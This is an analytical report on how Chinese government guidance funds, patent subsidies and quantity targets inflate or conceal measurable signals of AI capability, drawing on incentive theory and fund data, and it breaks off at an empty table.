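# How State Guidance Funds and Subsidy Targets Distort Signals of AI Capability

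## Guidance funds, subsidy targets and the signals outsiders read

Governments that want a strong artificial intelligence (AI) industry support it with investment funds, tax breaks, grants and numerical targets. China does this on an unusually large scale. Its best-known tool is the government guidance fund, an investment fund that a central or local government sets up to draw other capital into sectors the state has chosen. Analysts abroad judge Chinese AI partly by measuring what these policies pay for or reward, such as investment, patents, papers and new companies.

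China looks dominant in AI when judged by patents alone, but nearly absent when judged by private investment alone. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that China accounted for 74.2% of AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States for 12.1%. In 2025, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China.

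State policy affects both China's patent count and its AI investment total. Since 2006 the central government has set innovation targets for local governments, including targets for patents. The investment total leaves out government-backed money. Stanford HAI estimates that guidance funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all the private AI investment it records for China from 2013 to 2025 ($131.8 billion).

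In the index, "private" describes the type of deal, such as a venture capital round, and not who owns the money. Yue (2025), in *Balancing Safety, Returns and Local Economic Benefits*, puts the share of government investment funds at more than 80% of the funding in China's primary market, where investors buy stakes directly from companies. Some of the $12.4 billion therefore probably came from the state, and adding guidance-fund money to the private figure would probably count some of it twice.

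### How the money reaches a company

The current national policy on these funds, the State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions* (2025), defines them as funds that governments at any level set up from their budgets, alone or with "social capital", and that use market methods such as buying shares. Social capital means any money from outside the government budget, including money from state-owned enterprises and state-run banks, but many commentators treat it as if it were all private.

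Most guidance funds are limited partnerships, the usual legal form in venture capital. A fund manager (the "general partner") picks the investments and runs the fund day to day. Outside investors (the "limited partners") put in capital and share the gains or losses. According to Luong, Arnold and Murphy's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021), the manager may be a body created by a government agency, a state-owned investment company or an independent professional firm. The sponsoring government sets a fundraising target, pays part of it from the budget and seeks the rest, typically 70 to 80% of the target, from outside investors. To attract them, it may give up its own interest payments or agree to absorb their losses.

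*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes greater state control, with a government agency itself acting as general partner, keeping a veto and supplying most of the capital. Practice seems to vary widely between funds, which may explain part of the difference. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, by Wei, Ang and Jia, cites a survey by Zero2IPO, the Chinese research firm whose database is used in much of the work on this subject. In that survey, finance departments or state-asset regulators acted as observers in 31% of funds, gave final approval to investments in 29%, and had seats on the investment committee in 25%.

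Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of the money from government funds, and 82% of the transactions, passed through intermediate funds before reaching companies. They had to follow shareholdings four layers down to trace more than 90% of the investments to specific firms.

Wei and colleagues describe one such chain. In 2015 the central government set up the National Emerging Industry Venture Capital Guidance Fund, a "mother fund" that invests in other funds, with a target of 40 billion yuan. One of its main sub-funds, which dates from 2017, raised around 18 billion yuan from investors including the Ministry of Finance, the Postal Savings Bank and the state investment company that manages it. That sub-fund has backed further sub-funds and start-ups, including Hangzhou National Chip, which works on integrated circuits and AI. A record of the last transaction in a chain like this shows a venture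 fund buying shares in a chip designer, but doesn't show the ministry's investment several steps earlier.

Each layer can attach its own conditions. The most common local one is the reinvestment requirement (*fantou*), under which a fund or company must bring a set amount of business back to the locality that financed it. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* draws on interviews with Chinese investors and start-up employees to explain how such conditions affect the way companies use the money. A national fund may have a horizon of 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want visible progress before their next review, and private venture firms need early exits. By the time capital reaches a company, it often comes with a demand for results within three to five years, and companies shift resources from long-term work to tangible local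 projects.

Reinvestment clauses can distort counts of AI companies and projects. A firm that opens a subsidiary to satisfy such a clause adds an AI company to that city's total, whether or not any research happens there.

### From the 2005 decree to the funds of 2025

China's central government tried out "industrial investment funds" in the mid-1990s. The term "guidance fund" became official in 2005, when the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning ministry, issued a three-paragraph decree allowing national and local governments to set up venture capital guidance funds. Regulations for local funds followed between 2007 and 2012, and the number of new funds then rose sharply. Beraja and colleagues count an average of 238 new funds a year from 2013 to 2018, and 115 a year since 2019. Other researchers date the boom a little differently (Luong and colleagues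 put it at 2015–2018), but the peak was in 2016, with more than 400 new funds.

Luong and colleagues point to several causes of the boom in guidance funds: central government promotion, loose regulation, new limits on other ways local governments had been spending, and imitation among local officials. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) traces the shift to these funds to a reform of the national Budget Law. The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China* gives a similar explanation, that the older model of local development had piled up debt and could not keep growing fast. AI was not the main cause, so the jump in the number of funds in 2016 is weak evidence of a technological jump. Much of the increase reflects a change in how local governments paid for their projects.

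The fund most directly relevant to AI hardware is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", whose main funders from 2014 were the Ministry of Finance and the China Development Bank. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, against a target of 120 billion, and bought stakes in chipmakers such as SMIC and the memory producer YMTC. It added phases of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024.

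In 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, the plan directed the existing network of government funds toward AI rather than creating new funding mechanisms.

Deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 and roughly 20% in 2023, according to Wang. Tension between the US and China drove the fall, and a US executive order of August 2023 restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology sped it up. By 2024, state-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions from limited partners. China's low private investment figure is therefore partly a result of US policy as well as Chinese policy.

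Two national funds date from 2025. One is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which the industry and finance ministries set up in January with 60 billion yuan for early-stage companies across the AI supply chain, from computing and data to robots and self-driving vehicles. Part of that money came from the Big Fund's third phase, so adding the headline figures for the AI fund and the third phase counts some of it twice.

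Less than a year later the NDRC and the finance ministry launched a national venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan. It has three tiers. The national company seeds three regional funds, for the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Shenzhen. The regional funds then seed sub-funds, which private venture firms typically run. The government hopes the fund will attract a trillion yuan of regional and private capital over its lifetime.

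That hope already appears in the data that outsiders read. The AI Index timeline has an entry for March 2025 on "a $138 billion state VC fund". The sum is about a trillion yuan, so the entry almost certainly refers to this fund, at ten times its actual size. Three figures are easy to confuse: target capital, which a fund announces it will raise; committed capital, which investors have promised; and paid-in capital, which they have handed over. The trillion yuan is less firm than any of these, because it includes money that others may one day invest alongside the fund.

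Beijing has since tried to control the funds. In its 2025 guidelines, the State Council warned of "homogenized competition", in which many local governments court the same technology companies with near-identical offers. It also put an end to funds that exist only to attract business to an area, according to KrASIA's *How will China’s government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?* In January 2026, the NDRC and three other departments added rules on where the funds should invest and a system for evaluating those choices, Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported.

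### Other instruments

Guidance funds exist alongside several older and newer rewards, many of which depend on a count. A quantity target is an official goal or reward condition based on a count, such as a number of patents per 10,000 people.

- **Patent and paper rewards.** Local governments subsidise patents, and universities have paid bonuses for publications.
- **High-tech tax status.** Companies that qualify pay a lower rate of income tax, and holding intellectual property helps them to qualify.
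- **Grants tied to a label.** The industry ministry's "Little Giant" programme, which began in 2018, singles out small companies in strategic sectors. It had 12,756 of them by July 2023, according to Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, and the first three batches were eligible for about 10 billion yuan in grants and subsidies between 2021 and 2025.
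- **Computing vouchers.** Local governments cover part of what a company pays to rent computing power.
- **Adoption and industry targets.** Under the national "AI+" campaign to spread AI through the economy, provinces set figures of their own. Liaoning, in the north-east, plans an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

### Three kinds of signal and two kinds of error

A capability signal is any observable fact that people use to infer what a country's or firm's AI systems can do. Input signals are money and computing power. Output signals are patents, papers, and numbers of firms or models. Direct signals are tests of the systems themselves.

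Stanford's 2026 report covers inputs, outputs and direct tests, and the results differ. The United States leads 23 to 1 in private investment, an input. China leads about 6 to 1 in patents, an output, but the United States leads in notable models, also an output, with 50 to China's 30 in 2025. (The later web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 and 35, probably because the research group Epoch AI keeps adding models to the underlying database.) The gap nearly disappears on direct tests. Quartz's summary of the report puts Anthropic's best model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one as of March 2026.

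Signals can mislead in two ways. One is *inflation*, in which a signal rises without a matching rise in capability. After the release of ChatGPT, Chinese companies rushed to build their own language models, and by mid-2023 the country had at least 130, around 40% of the world total. Wang calls many of them nearly identical. The number of models had grown far faster than the range of things Chinese AI could do.

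*Concealment* means that a signal does not show capability that exists, whether or not anyone intended this. It can result from secrecy or from an ordinary gap in the data. For example, the developer DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and a company with such a parent has little need for the funding rounds that investment databases track. When DeepSeek's R1 model reached the global frontier in early 2025, even China's leaders seemed surprised, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

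Spending that inflates a measure of capability is not necessarily wasted. Wang argues that the crowded model market used up a great deal of capital but also cut the price of access to Chinese models by more than 90%, which helped the surviving companies find customers abroad. If Wang is right, the number of models overstated Chinese capability in 2023 even as competition among developers was raising it. A single subsidy can also make one measure overstate capability and another understate it. If state money pays a laboratory to file trivial patents, it inflates the patent count, and if the same money also pays for a good model, private investment figures will omit that spending.

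### Who reads the signals

Policymakers, journalists and executives widely cite the AI Index, as Quartz notes. In the 2024 testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong called China a leader in AI research based on its publications, citations and presence at top conferences. Luong also described patents as a "useful (albeit imperfect)" indicator.

Specialists have narrower questions. Forecasters extend the trends to estimate when Chinese developers will catch up or pull ahead. Defence analysts want to know what the Chinese military could field, so they also look at contracts, such as the one the People's Liberation Army awarded to the company 4Paradigm in 2020 for decision-making software. Safety evaluators, who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, must first decide which developers to focus on.

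Officials who run export and investment controls want to know whether the restrictions work, and the answer can depend on which signal they use. Dollar-denominated funds raised nearly 14% of Chinese venture capital in 2021 but barely 1% by early 2025. An official who watched that share would conclude that restricting American investment had worked. Wang thinks it changed little, because state capital came in and a lack of funding had never held Chinese AI companies back. But total venture fundraising in China fell in 2024 to its lowest level in almost a decade, so the state did not replace all the money that left.

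## Why rewarded numbers stop tracking capability

Many rewards in Chinese AI policy depend on a count. Economists and psychologists worked out decades ago why a count tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once money or careers depend on it, and why this happens in some cases and not others.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s central banks set policy using measures of the money supply, because these had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. The relationships then weakened, especially for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, stated this as a half-joking law that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes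 a target, is a later paraphrase.

The original form of Goodhart's law is narrower than the popular version and more useful here, because it concerns a relationship between two things. Analysts may have learned from countries where nobody paid for patents that patents and technical strength go together. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that this relationship holds in countries that pay for patents.

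*On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes an early test of the idea. Andersen (1985) compared several measures of money across a number of developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure had a different relationship with the economy from the untargeted ones. The same comparison could work for AI, by checking whether a rewarded number has drifted away from a similar unrewarded one.

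The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion from studying social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that it will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Campbell's examples show both effects. In Texarkana, a school district paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Soviet nail factories made large nails when planners judged them by the weight of their output, and small nails when planners judged them by the number produced. Campbell also noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although the city guarded its votes far more carefully.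 He thought they were right, because jobs and power depended on the votes and, at the time, very little depended on the census.

Campbell called this evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and neither law predicts how far a number will drift or when it will stay reliable. A model is more helpful for predicting both.

### One task that counts and one that doesn't

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Its running example is teaching, where tests measure pupils' basic skills but not their curiosity or creative thinking. The same model fits a local government that pays a technology company for patents.

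Suppose the company's founder divides effort between filing patents (t₁) and difficult research that may produce nothing for years (t₂). The government sees only the patent count, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck. It pays the founder w = αx + β, where β is a fixed grant and α is the reward per patent. The founder's cost of effort is C(t₁, t₂).

The founder increases each kind of effort until the burden of doing a little more equals the payment for it. An extra unit of filing brings in α, while extra research brings in nothing because no payment depends on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, so the founder still does some research.

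When α rises, the founder files more. This reduces research if filing and research compete for the same engineers and hours, but increases it if filing makes research easier, for instance because writing up an invention exposes gaps that the team then fills.

An invented cost function shows the size of the effect. Let C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁t₂ − 9(t₁ + t₂), where the last term is the founder's own interest in the work and c is positive if the tasks compete. The founder then chooses these amounts:

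| | Filing effort | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete (c = 0.5), no reward per patent | 6 | 6 |
| Tasks compete, reward of 3 per patent | 10 | 4 |
| Tasks help each other (c = −0.5), no reward per patent | 18 | 18 |
| Tasks help each other, reward of 3 per patent | 22 | 20 |

When patenting and research compete, the patent count rises by two-thirds while research falls by a third. When they help each other, the patent count rises by 22% and research by 11%. An outsider who sees only the patent count would observe an increase in both cases.

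Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out the best reward from the government's side. Write B₁ and B₂ for the value to the government of a little more filing and a little more research, r for the founder's dislike of risk, and σ² for the amount of luck in the count. Subscripts on C show how the marginal costs change, so that C₁₂ is the effect of one task on the cost of the other. Then:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

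When tasks compete, the government should subtract the value of the lost research in the numerator. In the invented case, C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, so if research is worth twice as much as filing, the best reward per patent is zero. The reward of 3 would raise the patent count by two-thirds but leave the total value of the work at 18 (6 + 2×6 before, and 10 + 2×4 after).

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a starker result when effort moves freely between tasks and the unmeasured task is essential. For example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. A bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to neglect care entirely, so a fixed fee is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

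These results suggest that a rewarded count remains a reasonable guide to capability if work on one task helps with the others, if the reward is small next to the other reasons for doing the work, or if somebody checks quality as well as quantity. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A company with a separate patent office would protect its researchers in this way, but its patent count would then measure how hard the patent office works.

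Outsiders can also limit the problem by comparing companies that are offered the same reward. If every company in a province gets the same reward, it can't explain why one files more patents than another, so their ranking may still be informative. Comparisons are much weaker between periods before and after a change in the reward, or between countries with different rewards, as in the headline comparison of Chinese and American patents.

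### Do officials win promotion by hitting numbers?

Unlike founders, local officials mostly can't collect cash for patents. The usual explanation for why they care about a count is the promotion tournament, in which leaders of comparable provinces or cities compete and the Communist Party promotes those with the best economic results.

The best-known evidence comes from *Political turnover and economic performance*, in which Li and Zhou (2005) followed China's top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. They found that faster growth made promotion more likely and removal from office less likely. Average growth over a leader's tenure mattered more than growth in any single year, so one exceptional year would help a leader less than steady growth.

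Replication attempts have cast serious doubt on this account. Su and Tao report in *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (2024) that in 2010 they and their colleagues corrected some errors in the data and could no longer reproduce Li and Zhou's result. The economist Michael Wiebe studied leaders one level down, in prefectures, which are roughly city regions. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), Wiebe reports finding no correlation between growth and promotion, and tracing the positive results of earlier papers to data errors or fragile modelling choices.

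Su and Tao also question whether the party's formal rules establish a tournament. The party assesses officials on five aspects, including work achievement, and growth is only a small part of that one. Final ratings rest on the opinions of colleagues, subordinates and superiors, and no formal rule connects the ratings to promotion. In Su and Tao's data on provincial leaders from 1978 to 2020, economic performance did not improve an official's chances of promotion, but having worked closely with a top national leader did.

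More recent work points the other way. *Growth at the Margin* (Chen, 2025) scored city leaders by the gap between actual growth and the official growth target, and found that a one-unit increase in the score raised the probability of promotion by 9–10%. Scores just above the target were 1.5 to 2 times as common as expected. This clustering suggests deliberate efforts to meet the target, but it can't show whether cities did so through extra output or adjusted statistics.

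*The Limits of Meritocracy*, a study of China's former One Child Policy, may explain part of the conflict. It compares two measures of how well mayors enforced the policy. Mayors' self-reported results predicted promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. This pattern is consistent with a government that wants to reward merit but underestimates how hard merit is to verify. If the same holds for technology targets, officials have good reason to inflate the numbers they report, while real performance does not help their careers.

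None of these studies tests AI targets, so applying their findings to patents or AI projects is a guess. This evidence does not justify treating promotion as a fixed reward per patent.

The rival explanations of what officials want also imply different distortions. Wiebe mentions that local leaders may have pursued growth for tax revenue, which they needed after a 1994 reform moved revenue to the central government. An official who needs taxes wants companies that earn money, which shell subsidiaries don't. If patrons decide careers, as Su and Tao believe, a quick and visible show of support for Beijing's priorities may help an official more than results. Wang does describe local governments rewriting their funds' mandates to show political alignment whenever Beijing names a new priority sector.

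### How 20 years become three

Promotion is one of several pressures between a ministry and a company. Local officials' short postings already shorten a national fund's 15-to-20-year horizon, and fund managers have their own deadlines. Chinese venture funds have shorter lives than Western ones, and stock market listings, the usual way for investors to cash out, have become harder to obtain.

Managers protect themselves with a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a deadline for listing or a target for revenue or valuation. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain such a clause, and that in roughly two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. By those figures, founders' own assets are at risk in about half of all deals. Funds have pursued founders' property and had those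 who can't pay placed on a national debtor blacklist.

Guidance from the Supreme People's Court added to the pressure by requiring investors to exercise a buyback right within six months of the event that triggers it. A fund that might have given a struggling company another year now has to act or risk losing its claim, and it also has reason to act before the company's other investors do.

In a hypothetical case, a national fund with a 20-year life invests in a city's fund just as a new mayor begins a five-year term. Setting up the city fund takes a year and choosing a company takes another, which leaves three years of the mayor's term. The city fund's manager invests 50 million yuan on condition that the company either lists within three years or buys back the stake with 8% simple interest a year. If the founder misses the deadline, the buyback costs 62 million yuan.

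The founder therefore works to a three-year deadline, the shortest in the chain. Extending the national fund's term from 20 years to 30 would not change that deadline.

A founder in this position has good reason to drop an eight-year research project for a product that can sell next year. Contract work for the city would help meet a revenue target, and a new funding round at a higher price would help meet a valuation target. Both would also make the company look stronger to outsiders who track revenue and valuations.

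How much research companies give up is unknown. The buyback figures come from Wang alone, and Wang does not measure the effect of buybacks on research. The harm probably varies by field, since three years is enough time for many language model releases but is short for designing a new kind of chip. A company with a rich parent, such as DeepSeek, can avoid the chain.

### A worked patent count

Suppose a city's companies file 1,000 AI patents a year, and 10% of them contain a real technical advance. The city then introduces a reward for each patent. Filings rise to 3,000, but only 5% of them contain a real advance. These numbers are invented.

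| | Patents | Share novel | Novel patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| After the reward | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |
| After the reward, if filing displaces research | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |

In the second row, the patent count has tripled, while the number of novel patents has risen by half. An analyst who uses the count to measure invention would greatly overestimate the increase. Only 50 of the 2,000 additional patents (2.5%) are novel, a lower share than the average for all patents in that row.

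In the third row, the direction is wrong as well, because the count still triples while novel patents fall from 100 to 60. At a novel share of 3.3%, the number of novel patents would be unchanged, since 3.3% of 3,000 is the original 100. If companies merely added trivial patents to the research they were already doing, the share would fall only to 3.3%. It can fall further only if the reward reduces novel work, as in the multitask model when filing and research compete for the same people.

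Patent counts can rank cities wrongly even where they show trends correctly. A neighbouring city that pays no reward might file 1,500 patents, 12% of them novel. It would have 180 novel patents to the first city's 150, despite filing half as many overall.

An analyst needs the share of patents that are novel as well as the total count, for both periods. Economists have tried to estimate the real trade-off with a calibrated model of China's patent subsidies. Even a perfect count of novel patents would only indirectly measure what a country's AI systems can do.

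### When hiding pays better

This reasoning assumes that a higher number brings a reward. If it brings trouble instead, agents have a reason to conceal what they can do. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for a negative α, meaning that pay falls as measured performance rises, and point out that an agent may be able to lower measured performance without effort. Campbell had heard rumours that staff in American schools ran the first test of the year in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger.

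Foreign sanctions can make α negative. After the American investment order of August 2023, an AI start-up that hoped to keep its American investors had a reason to call itself a software company. A company that depends on imported chips has a similar reason to say little about how many it owns or whether the military is a customer.

Audits can have the same effect. Suppose a company buys computers with a grant for traffic management and then uses them to train a language model. The capability is real, but the company would not want any record to connect the model to the grant.

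Blame for waste can also distort the numbers. Wang describes a Politburo campaign against ruinous competition, NDRC instructions to avoid duplicate investment, and tighter approval for new data centres. A city that wants another data centre may now do better to describe it as something else, and a count of AI projects would then miss it.

Officials may also hold back good results if they expect a higher target next year. The cluster of growth scores that Chen found just above the target could include cities that did this, as well as cities that struggled to reach the target. But Chen also found that beating the target by more improves the chance of promotion, so officials who hold back reduce their own chances.

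A company can face pressure to inflate and to conceal at the same time, as when a city pays it for patents and a foreign government restricts chips. It will show each audience a different number if it can. If both see the same number, it will probably inflate or understate that number depending on which audience it has more to gain or lose from. Companies are therefore most likely to inflate patent and project counts, which earn money at home and attract little attention from sanctions officials, and most likely to conceal chip stocks, computing power and military customers.

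## How much fund money reaches AI firms

Published totals for China's guidance funds range from about 4 trillion yuan to more than 10 trillion, mainly because some count fundraising targets and others count money that investors have promised or supplied. Only part of any of these totals has reached companies, and only part of that went to AI. The best available estimate for AI is $184 billion between 2000 and 2023, but it uses a very broad definition of an AI company.

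### Targets, promises and payments

Wei and colleagues used Zero2IPO's records to count China's guidance funds and found 1,849 by the end of 2021. Governments had set these funds targets totaling 10.18 trillion yuan, or about $1.5 trillion. Only 480 of the funds (26%) had reached their target size. More than 61% were still raising money, and the rest were newly set up, in liquidation or in some other state.

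Investors may have supplied more than 26% of the money, since a fund that has raised nine-tenths of its target still counts as falling short. According to an earlier Zero2IPO report, which Wei and colleagues cite, the funds had targets of around 10 trillion yuan in 2019 and had raised around 4 trillion, or 40%.

Only 633 funds (34%) had a recorded investment in a company or another fund. The true share is probably higher, because Zero2IPO relies on public records and, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, may miss some funds and deals. In a sample of 36 funds from 11 provinces, national auditors found that only six (17%) had made no investments. Wei and colleagues call their own result "even more dire", but missing records and the auditors' choice of funds could each explain part of the difference.

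*New Rules Address the Pain Points of Technology Investment* (Zhang, 2026), an analysis for the credit-rating company Lianhe Ratings, gives a newer total. As of 2024, China had 2,023 industrial and venture guidance funds with 6.44 trillion yuan of committed capital. Investors often pay in instalments as the fund manager finds deals, so this total doesn't measure how much money the funds have received. It also can't be used to measure progress towards the 10.18 trillion yuan target, because the two figures have different dates and may cover different funds.

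Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost oversight of private investment funds* (2026) reported in June 2026 that China's private investment funds held 23 trillion yuan in assets. "Private" means that the funds don't sell shares to the general public. The total includes funds that trade on the stock market, and much of it has nothing to do with the state or with technology. Xinhua also reported that private-equity and venture funds had invested 4.7 trillion yuan in "new economy" projects.

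| Amount | What it measures | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.18 trillion yuan | Target capital of guidance funds | 2021 | Wei and colleagues |
| About 4 trillion yuan | Capital that guidance funds had raised | 2019 | Zero2IPO, cited by Wei and colleagues |
| 6.44 trillion yuan | Committed capital of industrial and venture guidance funds | 2024 | Zhang |
| 4.7 trillion yuan | Money that all private-equity and venture funds had put into the "new economy" | 2026 | Xinhua |
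| 23 trillion yuan | Assets of all private investment funds | 2026 | Xinhua |

None of these amounts is a national total of the capital paid into guidance funds. "Raised" in the 2019 figure could mean either committed or paid in.

In *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, Chen (2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the new capital commitments that the data company Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. This does not necessarily mean that the state is spending more, because its share also rises when private investors leave.

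"State-affiliated" is also a wider category than "guidance fund". Chongqing's *Interim Measures for the Management of State-owned Investment Funds* (2026), for example, separate government investment funds, which use budget money, from funds that state-owned enterprises finance. Analysts who include the second kind will get a larger total for what may look like the same quantity.

### Why so many funds fall short

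Wei and colleagues give four explanations for the gap between targets and results. These are based partly on interviews with only five people, all in Beijing, so they are less well supported than the counts.

The best venture firms often don't want government money. One executive explained that they can easily raise capital elsewhere, and that most guidance funds offer little compared with what these firms already manage. The money also comes with restrictions on where to invest. Local governments expect private investors to put in two to three times as much as the fund does, which would make private money 67–75% of the total. When national auditors examined 235 funds in 16 provinces in 2016, private money made up 15%.

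Many places also lack companies worth backing. Another executive said that almost every province has a guidance fund for biomedicine but only a few cities have a well-developed biomedical industry.

Leadership changes make this worse. New leaders get little credit for a predecessor's fund and may prefer to start their own, leaving the old one idle, as seems to have happened with Guizhou's big-data fund. The number of funds can therefore grow without any increase in investment.

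The last explanation is that a fund's performance is hard to judge. Venture investors expect some of their companies to fail, so a loss could reflect corruption, a poor decision or bad luck. During an anti-corruption campaign, officials who might be blamed for losing state assets have good reason to announce a large fund and then invest very little of it.

These problems are worst away from the coast. The second executive estimated that governments in coastal provinces such as Zhejiang and Jiangsu can secure as much as 70% of a fund's target, while some northern provinces contribute at most 10% and leave the venture firm to raise the rest. Funds in the eastern and central regions reached their targets more often than those in the west and north-east. The east had 52% of the funds that had made at least one investment.

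Beraja and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their data, government fund capital is spread fairly evenly across the country, and poorer provinces have a larger share of it than of AI companies. Both findings can be true if many inland funds have capital on their books but invest little of it, in which case a map of fund capital would exaggerate how much investment is happening inland.

Even rich cities have idle funds. In 2021, Shenzhen closed 19 inactive sub-funds and took back 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them. Anyone who had added up the city's announcements would have counted that money as support for industry.

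### Following the money through four layers

Beraja and colleagues started from the 1,863 government funds they found in Zero2IPO and a rival database, CVSource. They looked up each fund in Tianyancha, a database of official company registrations that covers more than 80 million Chinese firms and lists their shareholders. When a government fund owned part of another fund, they looked up that fund's holdings too, down to the fourth layer. They stopped following a chain when it reached a company that made goods or sold services. In total, they traced holdings through 6,514 intermediate funds to 45,419 companies.

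Ownership records can reveal investments that nobody announced. The commercial databases rely largely on public and self-reported information, and Beraja and colleagues warn that this information may over-represent well-known, late-stage and successful deals.

Funds that mix public and private money can lead researchers to overcount government investment. Suppose a government fund supplies 100 million yuan of a 400-million-yuan sub-fund, which then spends 40 million on shares in a robot maker. The government's part of that purchase is 10 million yuan, but a researcher who counts the whole purchase will record 40 million. Beraja and colleagues do not explain how they divide such purchases, so their totals may include some private money.

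They also describe their main total in two ways. In the introduction, they write that government funds "invested in 912 billion USD" over the decade to mid-2023, but in the description of the data, they call $912 billion the funds' "total capital". The second description is more plausible. At 7 yuan to the dollar, $912 billion is about 6.4 trillion yuan, very close to the committed capital that Zhang reports for 2024. It is also well above the 4.7 trillion yuan that all private-equity and venture funds had put into the new economy by 2026, although guidance funds may also invest in other sectors.

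AI companies received 23% of the government funds' investment by value. That share of $912 billion would be about $210 billion, but Beraja and colleagues estimate that AI companies received $184 billion. Stanford HAI's AI Index also uses $184 billion, but it cites their paper, so its figure is not an independent estimate.

The $26 billion difference between $184 billion and $210 billion probably comes from applying the 23% share to the wrong base. If $184 billion is 23% of the money invested, the total invested was about $800 billion, or 88% of the $912 billion in fund capital. Beraja and colleagues traced a little over 90% of the money to companies, so untraced money could account for most of the remaining 12%, and rounding could explain the rest. They do not give this explanation themselves. The $184 billion figure is safer because it is their direct total for AI companies, while $210 billion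 assumes that every dollar of fund capital reached a company.

### What makes a company an AI company?

Each company's registration record includes a "business scope", a description of what it does or plans to do. Beraja and colleagues labelled a company as AI if this description contained any of their keywords, which include "machine learning" and "computer vision", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million companies qualified, nearly 2% of those in the database.

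Few of these companies are likely to be building advanced AI. They had produced an average of 0.9 software products each by 2023, which means many must have produced none. A factory-equipment supplier could qualify through the word "automation", and a marketing agency through "big data".

The AI label is more believable for the 9,623 AI companies that received government fund money. Those with enough data for comparison had produced an average of 19.5 software products, but this number does not measure how advanced the products are.

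The keywords can also leave out important companies. A chipmaker whose registration mentions only integrated circuits would not count as an AI company, even if AI developers depend on its chips. The $184 billion could therefore include a lot of ordinary automation and exclude some of the spending that matters most for AI.

Companies also write their own descriptions. When governments favour AI, a company that wants their money has a reason to add AI terms to its description, so the measured share of investment in AI can rise even if companies' work hasn't changed. Tianyancha keeps past versions of each registration, so researchers could check this by counting only companies that used AI terms before their first government investment and seeing how far the $184 billion figure falls.

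The keyword label for AI companies works better for comparing investors, because the same keywords apply to government and private investments and errors should partly cancel out. AI companies received 23% of government fund investment by value and 21% of private venture investment. Either government funds favoured AI only slightly more than private investors did, or the label is too broad to show a larger difference.

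The average amounts are small for companies that might want to train leading models. The $184 billion went to 9,623 companies, an average of about $19 million each over the whole period. The funds made more than 20,000 AI investments, averaging no more than about $9 million each. Some companies must have received far more, but the total alone is not evidence that China has a few lavishly funded AI laboratories.

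### The state money missing from the AI Index

Private investment figures leave out state money. For that reason, Stanford HAI warns that its 2025 figures for private AI investment ($12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States) probably understate Chinese spending.

The $12.4 billion figure comes from the data company Quid, which counts only AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. By this measure, 161 Chinese AI companies received their first funding in 2025, compared with 1,953 American ones. Quid's definition is far narrower than one based on a keyword in a registration record, so the $12.4 billion and $184 billion figures cover different groups of companies.

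The two figures also cover different lengths of time. The $12.4 billion was invested in a single year, while the $184 billion built up over more than two decades, so adding them would not give a meaningful total.

A fairer calculation would add only the state money that companies received in 2025. The data from Beraja and colleagues end in 2023, but a rough guess can show how much this would change the result. Most guidance-fund money dates from the decade before 2023, so a tenth of the total, $18.4 billion, is a reasonable figure for a typical year. A recent year could be higher because the funds' AI investment grew steadily after 2015, so the table also includes a case with twice as much.

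| What counts as Chinese AI investment in 2025 | Total | US lead |
|---|---|---|
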